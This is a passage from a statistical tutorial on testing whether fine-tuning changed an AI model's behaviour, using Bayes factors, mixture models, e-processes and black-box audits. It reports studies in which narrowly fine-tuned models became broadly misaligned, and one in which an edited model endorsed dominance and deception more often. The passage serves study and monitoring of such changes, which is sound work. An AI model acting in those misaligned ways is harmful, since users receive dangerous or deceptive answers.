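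The developer should then vary the priors on the nuisance parameters. Sensitivity to τ does not by itself show that the data cannot separate the two changes, because the Bayes factor depends on τ even when the change is perfectly identifiable. Sensitivity to σ_J is more informative if it persists as the simulated evaluations get larger. In the table for the 10-point shift, the values for a σ_J of 5 points barely change after 2,400 prompts, and the gap between them and the values for a σ_J of 2 points is wider at 24,000 prompts than at 240.

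A developer who sees this pattern needs a different kind of data. If the judge changed, the developer could collect a few hundred human labels or rescore the base model's saved outputs. If German prompts were never tested, even a small German evaluation would provide more information about γ than another million English outputs.

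## When a parameter drops out of the model under the null

Sometimes the data can determine a parameter in general, but not when fine-tuning changed nothing. Suppose fine-tuning alters only a share ε of an AI model's outputs. The unaltered outputs are bad at the old rate p₀ and the altered ones at a new rate μ, so the overall rate is

θ_F = (1 − ε)p₀ + εμ

If ε is 0, no outputs are altered, so μ drops out of the statistical model. If μ equals p₀, the altered outputs are bad exactly as often as the rest, so ε drops out instead. The overall rate of bad outputs is unchanged in both cases.

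### Misalignment in some answers but not others

Emergent misalignment suits this kind of mixture because narrow fine-tuning usually produces misaligned answers only some of the time. In the original study, GPT-4o's rate was 6% or 20%, depending on the set of questions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial tips and dangerous suggestions for extreme sports. They drew eight outputs from each copy for each of 168 prompts outside those subjects. The judge marked 360 of the medical copy's 1,344 outputs as misaligned (26.8%), 464 of the financial copy's (34.5%) and 367 of the sports copy's (27.3%).

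*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The medical copy's total of 360 misaligned outputs fits very different degrees of unevenness. If every prompt had a misalignment rate of 26.8%, about 14 of the 168 would produce no misaligned output in eight tries. At the other extreme, 45 prompts could produce eight misaligned outputs each and the other 123 none.

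We can separate these cases by sampling several outputs per prompt, if ε is the share of prompts that fine-tuning altered. One yes/no output per prompt is not enough, because its probability depends only on the overall rate. Two are enough in principle when p₀ is known, because the share of prompts with two bad outputs gives a second equation. When both rates are unknown, *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) gives a condition that requires at least three.

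An estimate of ε also depends on how researchers score the outputs and prepare the training data. Haseeb and Tahir counted an output as misaligned only if it scored at least 70 out of 100 for coherence, while Domingues and colleagues required a score above 50. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately.

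Developers can easily test an AI model before the behaviour they are testing for has changed. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints saved during training. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the copies trained on insecure and secure code showed no significant difference in alignment at step 8 of 40, although the insecure-code copy had already learned 93% of its coding task. The parameters of a mixture fitted to such a checkpoint would have little or no meaning.

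### The same Bayes factor at ε = 0 and at μ = p₀

The Savage–Dickey ratio survives this loss of meaning. Suppose p₀ is known, and ε and μ have independent proper priors. Let L(ε, μ) be the likelihood and L₀ the likelihood when every output has rate p₀. At ε = 0, the ratio of posterior to prior density is

p₁(ε = 0 | data) / p₁(ε = 0) = ∫ L(0, μ) p₁(μ) dμ / p₁(data)

With ε at 0, the likelihood is L₀ for every value of μ, so it comes outside the integral. The prior on μ integrates to 1, which leaves

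L₀ / p₁(data) = BF01

The ratio at μ = p₀ gives the same result. Its numerator, ∫ L(ε, p₀) p₁(ε) dε, equals L₀ because the likelihood is again L₀ for every ε and the prior on ε integrates to 1.

A single output is enough to check this by hand. Let p₀ be 0.05, give ε and μ uniform priors, and suppose the output is bad. Its probability is 0.05 under the null model. Under the full model, the average of (1 − ε) × 0.05 is 0.025 and the average of εμ is 0.25, which add up to a probability of 0.275. The Bayes factor is 0.05/0.275, or 0.18.

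Averaging over μ gives a posterior density for ε of [0.05(1 − ε) + 0.5ε]/0.275, which is 0.18 at ε = 0. Averaging over ε gives a posterior density for μ of [0.025 + 0.5μ]/0.275, which is also 0.18 at μ = 0.05. Both prior densities are 1, so both Savage–Dickey ratios are 0.18, which equals the Bayes factor.

Dickey's condition does not restrict the prior on a parameter that drops out under the null, because the null model has no prior on that parameter to match. The parameters ε and μ need not even be independent, provided that the prior on the one that drops out is proper when conditioned on the null value.

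If p₀ is unknown, the condition applies to its prior too. Testing ε = 0 leaves the developer's prior for p₀ unchanged as long as ε is independent of p₀, but testing μ − p₀ = 0 multiplies that prior by the prior density of μ evaluated at p₀. If the developer expects altered outputs to be mostly bad and gives μ a prior that favours high values, the null model in the second test will also favour high rates.

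A version of this problem also arises in classical statistics, and Robert Davies studied it in papers published in 1977 and 1987. For each fixed μ, an analyst can compute an ordinary test statistic for ε = 0. The largest of these statistics over all values of μ does not follow the usual distribution, so the analyst must account for the search, and Davies derived bounds for this. The Bayes factor doesn't require this correction because it averages over μ instead of maximising, but the average depends on the prior for μ.

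### The change as a product

The change in the overall rate is δ = θ_F − p₀ = ε(μ − p₀). The plain Savage–Dickey ratio is undefined for a test of δ = 0.

A product is close to zero whenever either factor is. With uniform priors on ε and μ, the prior density of δ at a small positive value t is log[(1 − p₀)/t], where log is the natural logarithm. This grows without limit as t approaches zero, and the same happens on the negative side. The posterior density is infinite at zero too, because the likelihood is L₀ > 0 wherever the product is zero. The ratio is therefore infinity divided by infinity. (With Jeffreys priors on two rates, only the prior density was infinite, so the ratio was 0.)

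The ratio of probabilities still works. The table shows it for the single bad output, using smaller and smaller intervals around δ = 0.

| Interval around no change | Average prior density | Posterior probability / prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 percentage point | 4.1 | 0.188 |
| ±0.1 points | 6.4 | 0.182 |
| ±0.01 points | 8.7 | 0.182 |

The density in the middle column keeps rising, while the last column settles at the Bayes factor of 0.18. An analyst has to use the same interval for the prior and the posterior. Estimating the prior density within one point of zero and the posterior density within a tenth of a point would give 0.29 instead of 0.18. Density estimation software can introduce this error automatically, because it often smooths a wide prior more than a narrow posterior.

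Cameron generalised the Savage–Dickey ratio to distributions without ordinary densities. The generalised ratio is a Radon–Nikodym derivative, a function that gives the factor by which the data multiply the probability near each parameter value. It doesn't require separate prior and posterior densities, so it can be finite at δ = 0 even when both densities are infinite there. As with ordinary densities, requiring the ratio to be continuous at zero sets its value there to the limit of the posterior probability divided by the prior probability over shrinking intervals around zero.

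Cameron had more complicated priors in mind, such as those for statistical models with an unlimited number of mixture components. His example used 272 eruption times from the Old Faithful geyser and tested a parameter that controls how readily the analysis creates new components. Across 30 repetitions, the estimated Bayes factor in favour of the simpler statistical model averaged 3.9, with a standard deviation of 0.4. He expected other methods to be more efficient for harder problems.

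Because of the infinite density, small changes are much more plausible under the mixture than under a uniform prior on θ_F. Llama-2-7B produced 140 toxic outputs in 2,400. If we treat the base rate as known to be 6.25%, BF01 is 58 with a uniform prior on θ_F and 17 with uniform priors on ε and μ. The likelihood of the counts at any overall rate is the same in both analyses, so the whole difference comes from the prior on the change.

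### Vague priors on μ

The proof needs a proper prior on μ. A vague prior on an ordinary nuisance parameter can cancel because both statistical models contain that parameter, but μ appears only in the full model. If the prior on μ integrates to infinity, p₁(data) is infinite and the posterior doesn't exist, because the likelihood at ε = 0 stays at L₀ for every μ.

A proper but extremely wide prior also causes trouble. Suppose a developer analyses the judge's raw scores, assuming that unaltered outputs have a known normal distribution and altered ones a normal distribution centred on μ. As the prior on μ widens, nearly all of its probability falls on values far from every observed score. The full model then fits the data only if all n outputs are unaltered, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The average of this probability under a uniform prior on ε is 1/(n + 1), so BF01 approaches n + 1.

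With 2,400 outputs, the limit is 2,401 whatever the scores were. For rates, a developer can avoid the problem by giving μ a proper prior between 0 and 1.

### Where the posterior goes when nothing changed

Suppose p₀ is 5% and the fine-tuned model gives exactly 500 bad outputs in 10,000. With uniform priors on ε and μ, BF01 is 35 in favour of no change. Yet the posterior gives a 44% probability that fine-tuning altered more than a tenth of the outputs, because μ may be so close to 5% that altering them has no detectable effect on the overall rate. With 50,000 bad outputs in a million, the probability is still 31%. A report that gave only the estimate of ε could therefore suggest a widespread change when the overall rate had not moved.

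Rousseau and Mengersen, in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, studied what happens when a mixture has more components than it needs to fit the data. A surplus component can become empty, with a weight near zero, or it can merge with another component, so that the two share the weight and have nearly the same parameters. Which happens depends on the prior for the weights, even in very large samples.

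Near zero, that prior is proportional to ε^(α − 1), so α = 1 is uniform and smaller values of α put more probability on small weights. If each component has d parameters of its own, their theorem implies that surplus components empty when every α is below d/2 and merge when every α is above it. A rate is one parameter, so the threshold is 1/2, and a uniform prior leads to merging if the analyst has to estimate both rates from the fine-tuned outputs. When p₀ is known, a similar calculation gives a threshold of α = 1. The uniform prior is then exactly at the threshold, and the posterior keeps substantial probability on both small and large values of ε.

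Rousseau and Mengersen fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to simulated data from a single normal distribution, with samples of up to 5,000. When only the means and weights were unknown and the weights had a uniform prior, both estimated means approached the true mean as the sample grew, but the estimated weights remained unstable. When each component had more parameters, one component became effectively empty.

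They recommend small values of α because an empty component is easier to interpret than two merged ones. For the toxicity mixture, any α below 1 makes the prior density of ε infinite at zero, so the plain ratio at ε = 0 cannot be used. The ratio at μ = p₀ can still be used if μ has a finite, positive prior density there.

The shape of the posterior also makes sampling harder. On a plot of ε against μ, the combinations that mean "no change" form a T, with one arm along the edge at ε = 0 and the other along the line μ = p₀. Samplers that expect a roughly elliptical posterior can move slowly between the arms, and a normal proposal for bridge sampling would fit the shape poorly. The null value ε = 0 is at an edge, where kernel estimates are unreliable. The null value μ = p₀ is away from the edges, but the posterior has a narrow peak there. In the 10,000-output example, the posterior density averages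 21 within one percentage point of p₀, compared with 35 at the peak.

If neither rate is known and the analyst uses only the fine-tuned model's outputs, the component labels can also swap. A mixture with 30% of prompts at a rate of 2% and 70% at 8% is the same as one with 70% at 8% and 30% at 2%. A sampler may switch between the two descriptions, so its draws of ε mix values near 0.3 with values near 0.7. Including the base model's outputs largely prevents this, because the analyst can tell from them which rate is the old one. With p₀ known, the analyst can avoid sampling by computing the likelihood on a fine grid of ε and μ and adding up the results.

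### Why counting parameters fails

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a popular way to approximate a marginal likelihood. It takes the logarithm of the highest likelihood and subtracts (d/2) log n, where d is now the number of free parameters in the whole statistical model and n is the sample size. With p₀ known, the null model has no free parameters and the full model has two. If the observed rate exactly equals p₀, both models have the same highest likelihood, so BIC gives a BF01 of n.

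BIC assumes that the likelihood is concentrated in a small ellipse around its peak. The ellipse's width in each direction shrinks as 1/√n, so with two parameters its area shrinks as 1/n. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the likelihood is high all along the T. That region shrinks much more slowly than the ellipse, so the full model loses less of its marginal likelihood than BIC predicts.

Statisticians call such a statistical model singular. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives a formula that covers singular cases. Applied to this mixture, it is

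log p₁(data) = log L₀ − λ log n + (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term

Here λ is the learning coefficient, which replaces d/2, and m is its multiplicity. Both depend on how quickly the distribution of the data moves away from the null as the parameters change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures that distance, and for the mixture it behaves like ε²(μ − p₀)² near the null. When the divergence is a product of squares like this and the prior density is finite and positive, λ is 1/2 and m is the number of squared factors. Here m is 2, so BF01 grows like √n / log n.

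The table compares these growth rates with the actual Bayes factor when p₀ is 5%, exactly 5% of outputs are bad, there is one output per prompt, and both priors are uniform.

| Outputs n | BIC with two parameters | √n / log n | Actual BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 11 | 35 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 27 | 90 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 72 | 240 |

The third column leaves out constants, so it should match the actual Bayes factor only in how fast it grows. Between 10,000 and a million outputs, the column grows by a factor of 6.7 and the actual Bayes factor by about 7. The BIC approximation grows by a factor of 100, and at 10,000 outputs it already overstates the support for "no change" almost 300 times.

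With one output per prompt, only the overall rate can be estimated, so one could argue that the correct count is one parameter. BIC would then give √n, which is closer but still misses the logarithm. With several outputs per prompt, ε and μ can be estimated separately when there is a change, so the correct count is two, yet BF01 still grows like √n / log n when there is no change.

Drton and Plummer demonstrated the failure by simulation. They fitted a mixture of two normal distributions with three unknown parameters to samples of 50 to 100 observations. BIC predicts that twice the log marginal likelihood, measured relative to the likelihood under the true distribution, should fall by 3 for each unit of log n. When the data came from two well-separated components, it fell by 2.98. When they came from a single normal distribution, it fell by only 1.62, close to the 1.5 that singular theory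 predicts. BIC was therefore inaccurate when there was only one component, which is the case that matters for a finding of no change.

If neither rate is known and the developer has only the fine-tuned outputs, with at least three per prompt, the learning coefficient of the mixture is 3/4. Drton and Plummer take this value from *Newton Diagram and Stochastic Complexity in Mixture of Binomial Distributions*. The null model has one ordinary parameter and a coefficient of 1/2, so BF01 grows like n^(1/4). For 10,000 prompts, n^(1/4) is 10, while the corresponding factor from BIC is 10,000.

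A corrected criterion needs λ, but λ depends on whether anything changed, which is what the developer wants to find out. Drton and Plummer handle this by averaging the approximations for the different possibilities, with weights that depend on the data. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, agree that the number of parameters is usually a poor measure of complexity in such cases, but object that the method requires λ and m to be known in advance. They also question the use of Bayesian principles to reach what is at best an approximation.

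Watanabe's own criterion, WBIC, does not require λ. It averages the log-likelihood over a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n. However, *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) shows that WBIC's expected value leaves out the log log n term. For the toxicity mixture, where m is 2, this inflates BF01 by a factor of log n, or about 9 at 10,000 outputs. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) proposes estimating λ from the data and using the estimate in Drton and Plummer's criterion.

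The learning coefficient can also be calculated exactly for many statistical models with two parameters. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm for cases in which the distance from the truth behaves like a polynomial. The toxicity mixture with p₀ known is one of these cases, but it is simple enough to work out by hand. With so few parameters, a developer can also compute the marginal likelihood directly, without these approximations.

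### Low-rank adapters

LoRA adapters have the same product structure. Each weight matrix gets an added term BA, the product of two much thinner matrices. If B is zero, the AI model is unchanged whatever A contains. Training normally starts with B at zero and A at random values. Even after training, the AI model's behaviour does not determine A and B separately, because doubling B and halving A gives the same product.

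Drton and Plummer discuss a simple statistical analogue, a regression whose coefficient matrix is a product of this kind, with five rows and three columns in their example. If an analyst allows a product of rank 1 but the true matrix is zero, the learning coefficient is 3/2, whereas BIC uses 7/2. With 100 observations and constants left out, BF01 for "the matrix is zero" would be about 1,000, compared with 10 million from BIC.

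An adapter inside a language model is far more complicated because many nonlinear steps lie between its weights and the text. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that deep learning architectures generally violate the assumptions behind BIC, and that exact learning coefficients are known only for special cases. A test of BA = 0 that treated the weights as unknown and the outputs as data would therefore have the same singularity and no simple formula for the marginal likelihood.

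The developer also already knows that the weights changed, and the size of that change is a poor guide to behaviour. Domingues and colleagues found that their adapters for Qwen3.8-27B had converged and were active during the evaluation, yet the misalignment rate barely changed. They suggest this was because the adapters modified attention in only 16 of the 64 layers.

Haseeb and Tahir provide more evidence that the location of a change matters. Each of their AI models has 576 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In each fine-tuned copy, they selected five heads and replaced their contributions with those from the base model. On nine prompts with 16 outputs each, misalignment fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. When they replaced random sets of five heads from the same layers instead, the rates averaged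 55.3% and 42.6%. The effect was smaller in the medical copy, where misalignment fell from 38.9% to 22.9% with the selected heads and to 33.5% with the random sets.

Weights can still be useful for monitoring. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work on 7-billion-parameter AI models in which the direction of the weight updates revealed emergent misalignment during training. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, changes in the direction of the adapter weights did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

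A developer who wants to know whether behaviour changed should therefore compare the two overall rates directly. This avoids the singularity, because both rates keep their meaning when δ is zero. The mixture model reintroduces the singularity, so it is worth using only when the developer needs to know how many prompts fine-tuning affected and has several outputs per prompt.

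## Repeated checks and many behaviours

Developers update deployed systems repeatedly and usually check many metrics after each update. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of prompts and a fresh set. A developer who does this can mislead themselves by collecting outputs until the evidence looks strong, or by testing so many behaviours that a few seem to change by chance.

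### Looking until the evidence is strong

Repeated checks make an ordinary p-value unreliable. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an analyst who checks it after every observation and continues indefinitely is certain to reject a true null hypothesis. The rolling z-test that Li tried had the same flaw and frequently raised false alarms.

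A Bayes factor does better if the base rate is known. Take the earlier example with a known base rate of 10% and a uniform prior on the fine-tuned model's rate. If nothing changed, the expected value of BF10 after any number of outputs is

E[BF10] = Σ p(data | null) × [p(data | full) / p(data | null)] = Σ p(data | full) = 1

where the sum covers every possible set of results. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can be 20 or more at most 5% of the time. Ville's inequality extends this limit to the whole sequence of looks. Even if the developer recalculates BF10 after every output and never stops, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This is because the expected next value, given the outputs so far, always equals the current one, so no stopping rule can raise the average.

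Statisticians call such a sequence an *e-process*. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, define it as a sequence of non-negative numbers, each calculated from the data so far, whose expected value at stopping is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. The decision to stop can depend on past data but not on future data. Chugg and colleagues compare the sequence to the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler is unlikely ever to become rich.

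An *e-value* is the result of a single round of this game. A developer who calculates a separate e-value for each of 20 updates and reports the largest loses the protection against false alarms. Multiplying e-values from successive independent batches preserves that protection, although the product can differ from a Bayes factor for the pooled data. For example, with a known base rate of 10%, 6 bad outputs in 20 give a BF10 of 5.4. Multiplying the Bayes factors from two such batches gives 29, while analysing all 40 outputs together gives 83, because the pooled analysis uses the first batch to predict the second.

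The 5% limit also requires that the developer know the base rate exactly. If a developer treats an estimate of 6.25% as exact when the real rate is 6%, a million outputs from an unchanged AI model would put the observed rate about ten standard errors from the assumed one. Checking more often would make a false alarm more likely.

### When the common rate is unknown

In most comparisons, the null model contains an unknown common rate, and *Safe Testing* (2019) notes that most Bayes factors with such a null are not e-values. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that BF10 still averages 1 over the null model's prior, but an e-process must average at most 1 at every possible rate.

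One output from each AI model is enough to show this. With uniform priors, BF10 is 1.5 if one output is bad and the other is not, and 0.75 if they match. When both AI models have the rate θ, the expected BF10 is

0.75 × [1 + 2θ(1 − θ)]

If fine-tuning has not changed the behaviour, the expected BF10 averages 1 over all values of the common rate θ, but it varies with θ. With one output from each AI model, it is 1.125 at a rate of 50% and 0.83 at 6%. With 2,400 outputs from each, it is about 2.0 at 50% and 0.24 at 6%. The probability that a single check then gives a false BF10 of 20 or more is therefore at most about 10% at a rate of 50% and 1.2% at 6%. Uniform priors happen to be cautious about rare behaviours, but if the null model's prior gives little weight to the true rate, the expected BF10 could be far above 1.

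For repeated looks, the 5% limit also holds only on average over the prior. A uniform prior gives a 5% probability to rates below 5%, so the limit could hold even if every test at those rates gave a false alarm. The single-look figures suggest that this does not happen here, but Ville's inequality does not rule it out.

Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, checked the default Bayes factors for two rates that come from Gunel and Dickey's work. None of the versions that apply to this design gives valid e-values. Their replacement takes the outputs in blocks, such as one from each AI model. Before each block, the analyst uses earlier blocks to guess the two rates, g_B and g_F, and then multiplies the running total by

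[p(y_B | g_B) / p(y_B | g)] × [p(y_F | g_F) / p(y_F | g)]

where y_B and y_F are the two new results and g is the average of the two guesses. If the two AI models really share a rate, the expected values of the two brackets add up to exactly 2, whatever that rate is. Their product can then never exceed 1. With guesses of 6% and 12%, a block in which only the fine-tuned model's output is bad multiplies the total by 1.38, and one in which only the base model's output is bad multiplies it by 0.64.

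Turner and colleagues reanalysed a Swedish trial of when to induce labour, which investigators stopped early after six deaths in one group and none in the other. When their analysis included information about typical death rates, the running total reached 20 before the sixth death in all 1,000 simulated orderings of the data. An earlier Bayesian reanalysis found Bayes factors between 1 and 5.4, depending on the prior. Rare AI behaviours pose the same problem, and an analyst's prior information would also affect how soon the evidence becomes strong.

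If both AI models answer the same prompts, the paired Bayes factor avoids the difficulty because its fair-coin null has no unknown rate. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that every Bayes factor for a null with no free parameters behaves like the gambler's capital. The 5% limit therefore holds at any base rate, provided the prompts are independent draws. Eight disagreements in a row in the same direction would give a BF10 of 28.

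Bayesians often say that stopping rules don't matter, but they do not always mean the same thing. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, separate three claims:

- The Bayes factor for a given set of data is the same whatever made the analyst stop.
- The Bayes factor is calibrated. If the prior odds are equal and BF10 is 3, a change is three times as probable as no change, even when the analyst chose when to stop.
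- The probability of ever reaching a threshold when nothing changed has a fixed limit.

The first claim always holds for priors chosen in advance. The second holds when the true parameters are drawn from those priors, but *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) shows that it can fail for particular parameter values. The third can hold at every value of a nuisance parameter if the problem has a suitable symmetry, as it does for the unknown variance in a t-test. Turner and colleagues note that a common rate has no such symmetry.

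Stopping early in favour of "no change" carries a similar risk. If the full model is true, the probability that BF01 ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, but this too is an average over the changes that the full model's prior allows. If the rate really rises from 6% to 6.5% and τ is 10 percentage points, a single check at 2,400 prompts would give a BF01 above 10 about half the time. A developer who kept checking until BF01 exceeded 10 would get that result even more often.

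### The audit by Richter and colleagues

Richter and colleagues built an e-process for detecting changes in an AI model's behaviour and published it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. They intended it for internal and external audits. In an internal audit, a company keeps fine-tuning a model and wants to know whether unrelated behaviour has shifted. In an external audit, a regulator has certified a model and later checks, through the provider's interface, whether it still behaves the same way.

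The auditor sends each prompt to both versions, and a judge scores the two outputs from 0 to 1. The auditor's capital starts at 1 and is multiplied for each prompt by the betting score

[1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(current score)] / exp(ε)

Here ε is a tolerance, and φ is a small neural network trained to tell the two sets of scores apart. The auditor trains φ only on earlier batches, so it cannot fit chance patterns in the current one. The network's output is always between −1/2 and 1/2, which keeps the betting score positive. If ε is 0 and the two score distributions are identical, the two φ terms cancel on average and the expected betting score is 1. The auditor reports a change when the capital reaches 20.

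When ε is positive, the test has an interval null, which holds that the distance between the two score distributions is at most ε. Richter and colleagues measure this distance as the largest average gap that any allowed network could produce between the distributions. Under this null, the expected betting score is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1.

They first tested the exact version, with ε at 0, on toxicity. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-1.1-7B and Mistral-7B on unsafe answers and saved 10 corrupted checkpoints of each. They ran the audit 48 times per checkpoint, with up to 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The audit detected almost 80% of even the checkpoints closest to the original, and needed fewer samples for checkpoints further away. Detection typically took hundreds of prompts. When both sets of outputs came from the same AI model with different random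 seeds, the false positive rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 samples.

That last check used only 24 runs per AI model, so a single false alarm gives a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. An ordinary two-sample test, repeated after every batch, raised two false alarms in 24 runs for two of the three AI models, while the audit raised at most one for any model. These counts are too small to show much about the difference between the methods, and the mathematical proof is much better evidence of error control.

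To test the tolerance, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five groups of unrelated tasks, such as tagging parts of speech. Average toxicity rose in all five cases. They set ε to 0.0038, the estimated distance between the original AI model and itself under different sampling settings, and the audit detected every fine-tuned version. This is a sensible way to choose a tolerance, but 0.0038 is hard to convert into a number of extra toxic outputs. Their distance estimates for corrupted checkpoints kept rising as they used more data, up to the full prompt collection.

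Unlike a Bayes factor, the audit needs no prior for the size of the change, and its error limit holds for any distribution of scores. But it can't measure how strongly the data support "no change". In one translation test, Richter and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B with Aya-23-35B, and the audit found no difference beyond the tolerance in 10 runs of up to 600 samples. The true distance may have been within the tolerance, or it may have been larger and the network needed more data to detect it. A Bayes factor could have distinguished these two cases, given a prior that the developer could defend.

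The capital at the end of an audit does not by itself show that fine-tuning left a behaviour unchanged. Chugg and colleagues give the extreme case of a gambler who never bets, so the capital stays at 1 however false the null hypothesis is. They argue that a small e-value supports the null only if its inverse is an e-value for the reversed test and the alternative is one that people could take seriously. To control the error rate for a finding of no change, a developer could run a second e-process whose null hypothesis is that the change exceeds the tolerance.

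### Comparing whole outputs

A test on toxicity scores cannot detect that an AI model has become less accurate or more verbose. *RADE* proposes measuring the share of requests for which two versions of a model produce different types of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal, but warns that this misses changes in what the answers say.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare whole output distributions instead. They wanted to catch providers who secretly replace an open-weight AI model with an altered version. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor requests one output from the provider and generates 100 from a trusted local copy. The auditor scores each output based on how highly the local copy ranked each of its tokens among all possible next tokens, then finds where the provider's score falls among the 100 local ones. If the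 two AI models are the same, these positions, one per prompt, should be spread evenly from 0 to 1. The auditor checks this with a Cramér–von Mises test.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B on 500 examples, using either harmless instructions or harmful answers. The test detected a difference within the first pass through the data in both cases. A toxicity test might have missed the effect of the harmless instructions. The rank test was much weaker at detecting 8-bit quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

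This sensitivity is useful for catching a substituted AI model, but less so for judging fine-tuning, which almost always changes the output distribution. A rejection does not identify which behaviour changed or whether the change matters. In one check of a commercial provider, a rival test based on matching characters flagged a difference every time, mostly because the provider dropped the space at the start of each output. The rank test was less sensitive to that formatting difference, but it reduces each output to one number. Zhu and colleagues also capped outputs at 30 tokens, so the test could miss a change that appears only later in an answer. Because it uses an ordinary p-value, an auditor who repeats it after every update takes a new 5% risk of a false alarm each time.

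### A hundred behaviours

Suppose a developer tests 100 behaviours, each with a 1% prior probability of having changed. A BF10 of 20 turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into posterior odds of 20 to 99, which is a 17% probability of a change. The developer would need a BF10 of 99 to reach a 50% probability, and about 1,900 to reach 95%.

The 17% probability of a real change applies to a BF10 of exactly 20, and a list of all behaviours above 20 would be more reliable. With 2,400 prompts, rates near 6% and a τ of 3 points, an unchanged behaviour reaches a BF10 of 20 about 0.2% of the time and a changed one about 49% of the time. If 99 behaviours were unchanged and one had changed, the list would contain an average of 0.2 unchanged behaviours and 0.5 changed ones, so about 70% of its entries would be real changes. That share is high mainly because of the entries with the largest Bayes factors, so the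 developer should still treat entries just above 20 with suspicion.

Prior odds also matter for findings of no change. If 100 behaviours are independent and each has a 1% prior probability of having changed, there is a 63% chance that at least one did. A BF01 of 5 for every behaviour would reduce that to 18%. Independence is a strong assumption, since emergent misalignment can affect many behaviours together. After finding one clear change, a developer should raise the prior probability for related behaviours, which a hierarchical model can do automatically.

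The usual non-Bayesian approach is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest position i at which the p-value is no more than q × i/m, and accepts the findings up to that position. With q at 0.05 and 135 tests, a lone finding would need a p-value below 0.0004, but if 108 findings pass, the cut-off is 0.04. The cut-off therefore rises when many behaviours have changed, much as a Bayesian would raise the prior odds. Like the 70% above, the limit applies to the whole list, and the weakest finding on it may be much less reliable.

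### Searching for changes nobody predicted

Both approaches assume that the developer has a list of behaviours to test. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) generate the list from the outputs. They group similar prompts and collect outputs from the original and altered AI models. A language model is given about 20 pairs of outputs from a group and writes a hypothesis about how the two AI models differ. A second language model is given the hypothesis and a held-out output, but is not told which AI model produced it, and scores how well the output fits the description of each AI model. If the scores separate the two AI models after Benjamini–Hochberg correction at q = 0.05, the hypothesis counts as validated. Held-out outputs are essential because a hypothesis would tend to fit the examples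 it was based on.

To check the method, the researchers gave an AI model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. Over four runs per persona, the method always recovered the persona in at least one group of unrelated prompts, and in 65% of the groups on average. They then examined three real interventions. The table shows the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs, with the number tested in brackets.

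| Intervention | Persona statements (135) | BOLD, open-ended completions (50) | TruthfulQA, common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama-3.1-8B on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts in Llama-3-8B | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Making Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

A fixed metric can miss changes in behaviour, as the fact-editing result shows. Standard yes/no persona questions found almost no change, but in longer outputs the edited AI model drifted towards Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. One of the edited facts concerned Albania's capital. The model also endorsed dominance and deception more often, which nobody had intended.

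Pope and colleagues found no validated hypotheses on persona statements for the unlearning intervention, and read this as a sign that the intervention avoided large side-effects on values and personality. That seems fair for large effects, but subtler changes could have gone unnoticed. False-discovery-rate control does not measure support for "no change", and even the validated hypotheses on BOLD separated the two AI models only slightly better than chance. A validated hypothesis can also combine several differences, so a developer who wants to know how much one behaviour changed should measure it with a separate metric on fresh prompts.

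### Release checks, monitoring and search

Bayes factors are best suited to one-off release decisions, because the developer can fix the prompts, priors and tolerance in advance and may need positive evidence that behaviour has not changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a workflow that could use them. An organisation first defines which failures are unacceptable in its application, then groups test items by risk, runs each item several times and compares each group with its own threshold. If it uses Bayes factors for these comparisons, the prior odds should reflect the number of groups.

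Continuous monitoring can run indefinitely, and a change may come after months of stability. An ordinary Bayes factor is slow to detect such a change because the new evidence must first outweigh all the earlier evidence for no change. After 10,000 outputs at exactly the known base rate of 10%, BF01 is about 133 with a uniform prior, so the Bayes factor would have to change by a factor of about 2,700 for BF10 to reach 20.

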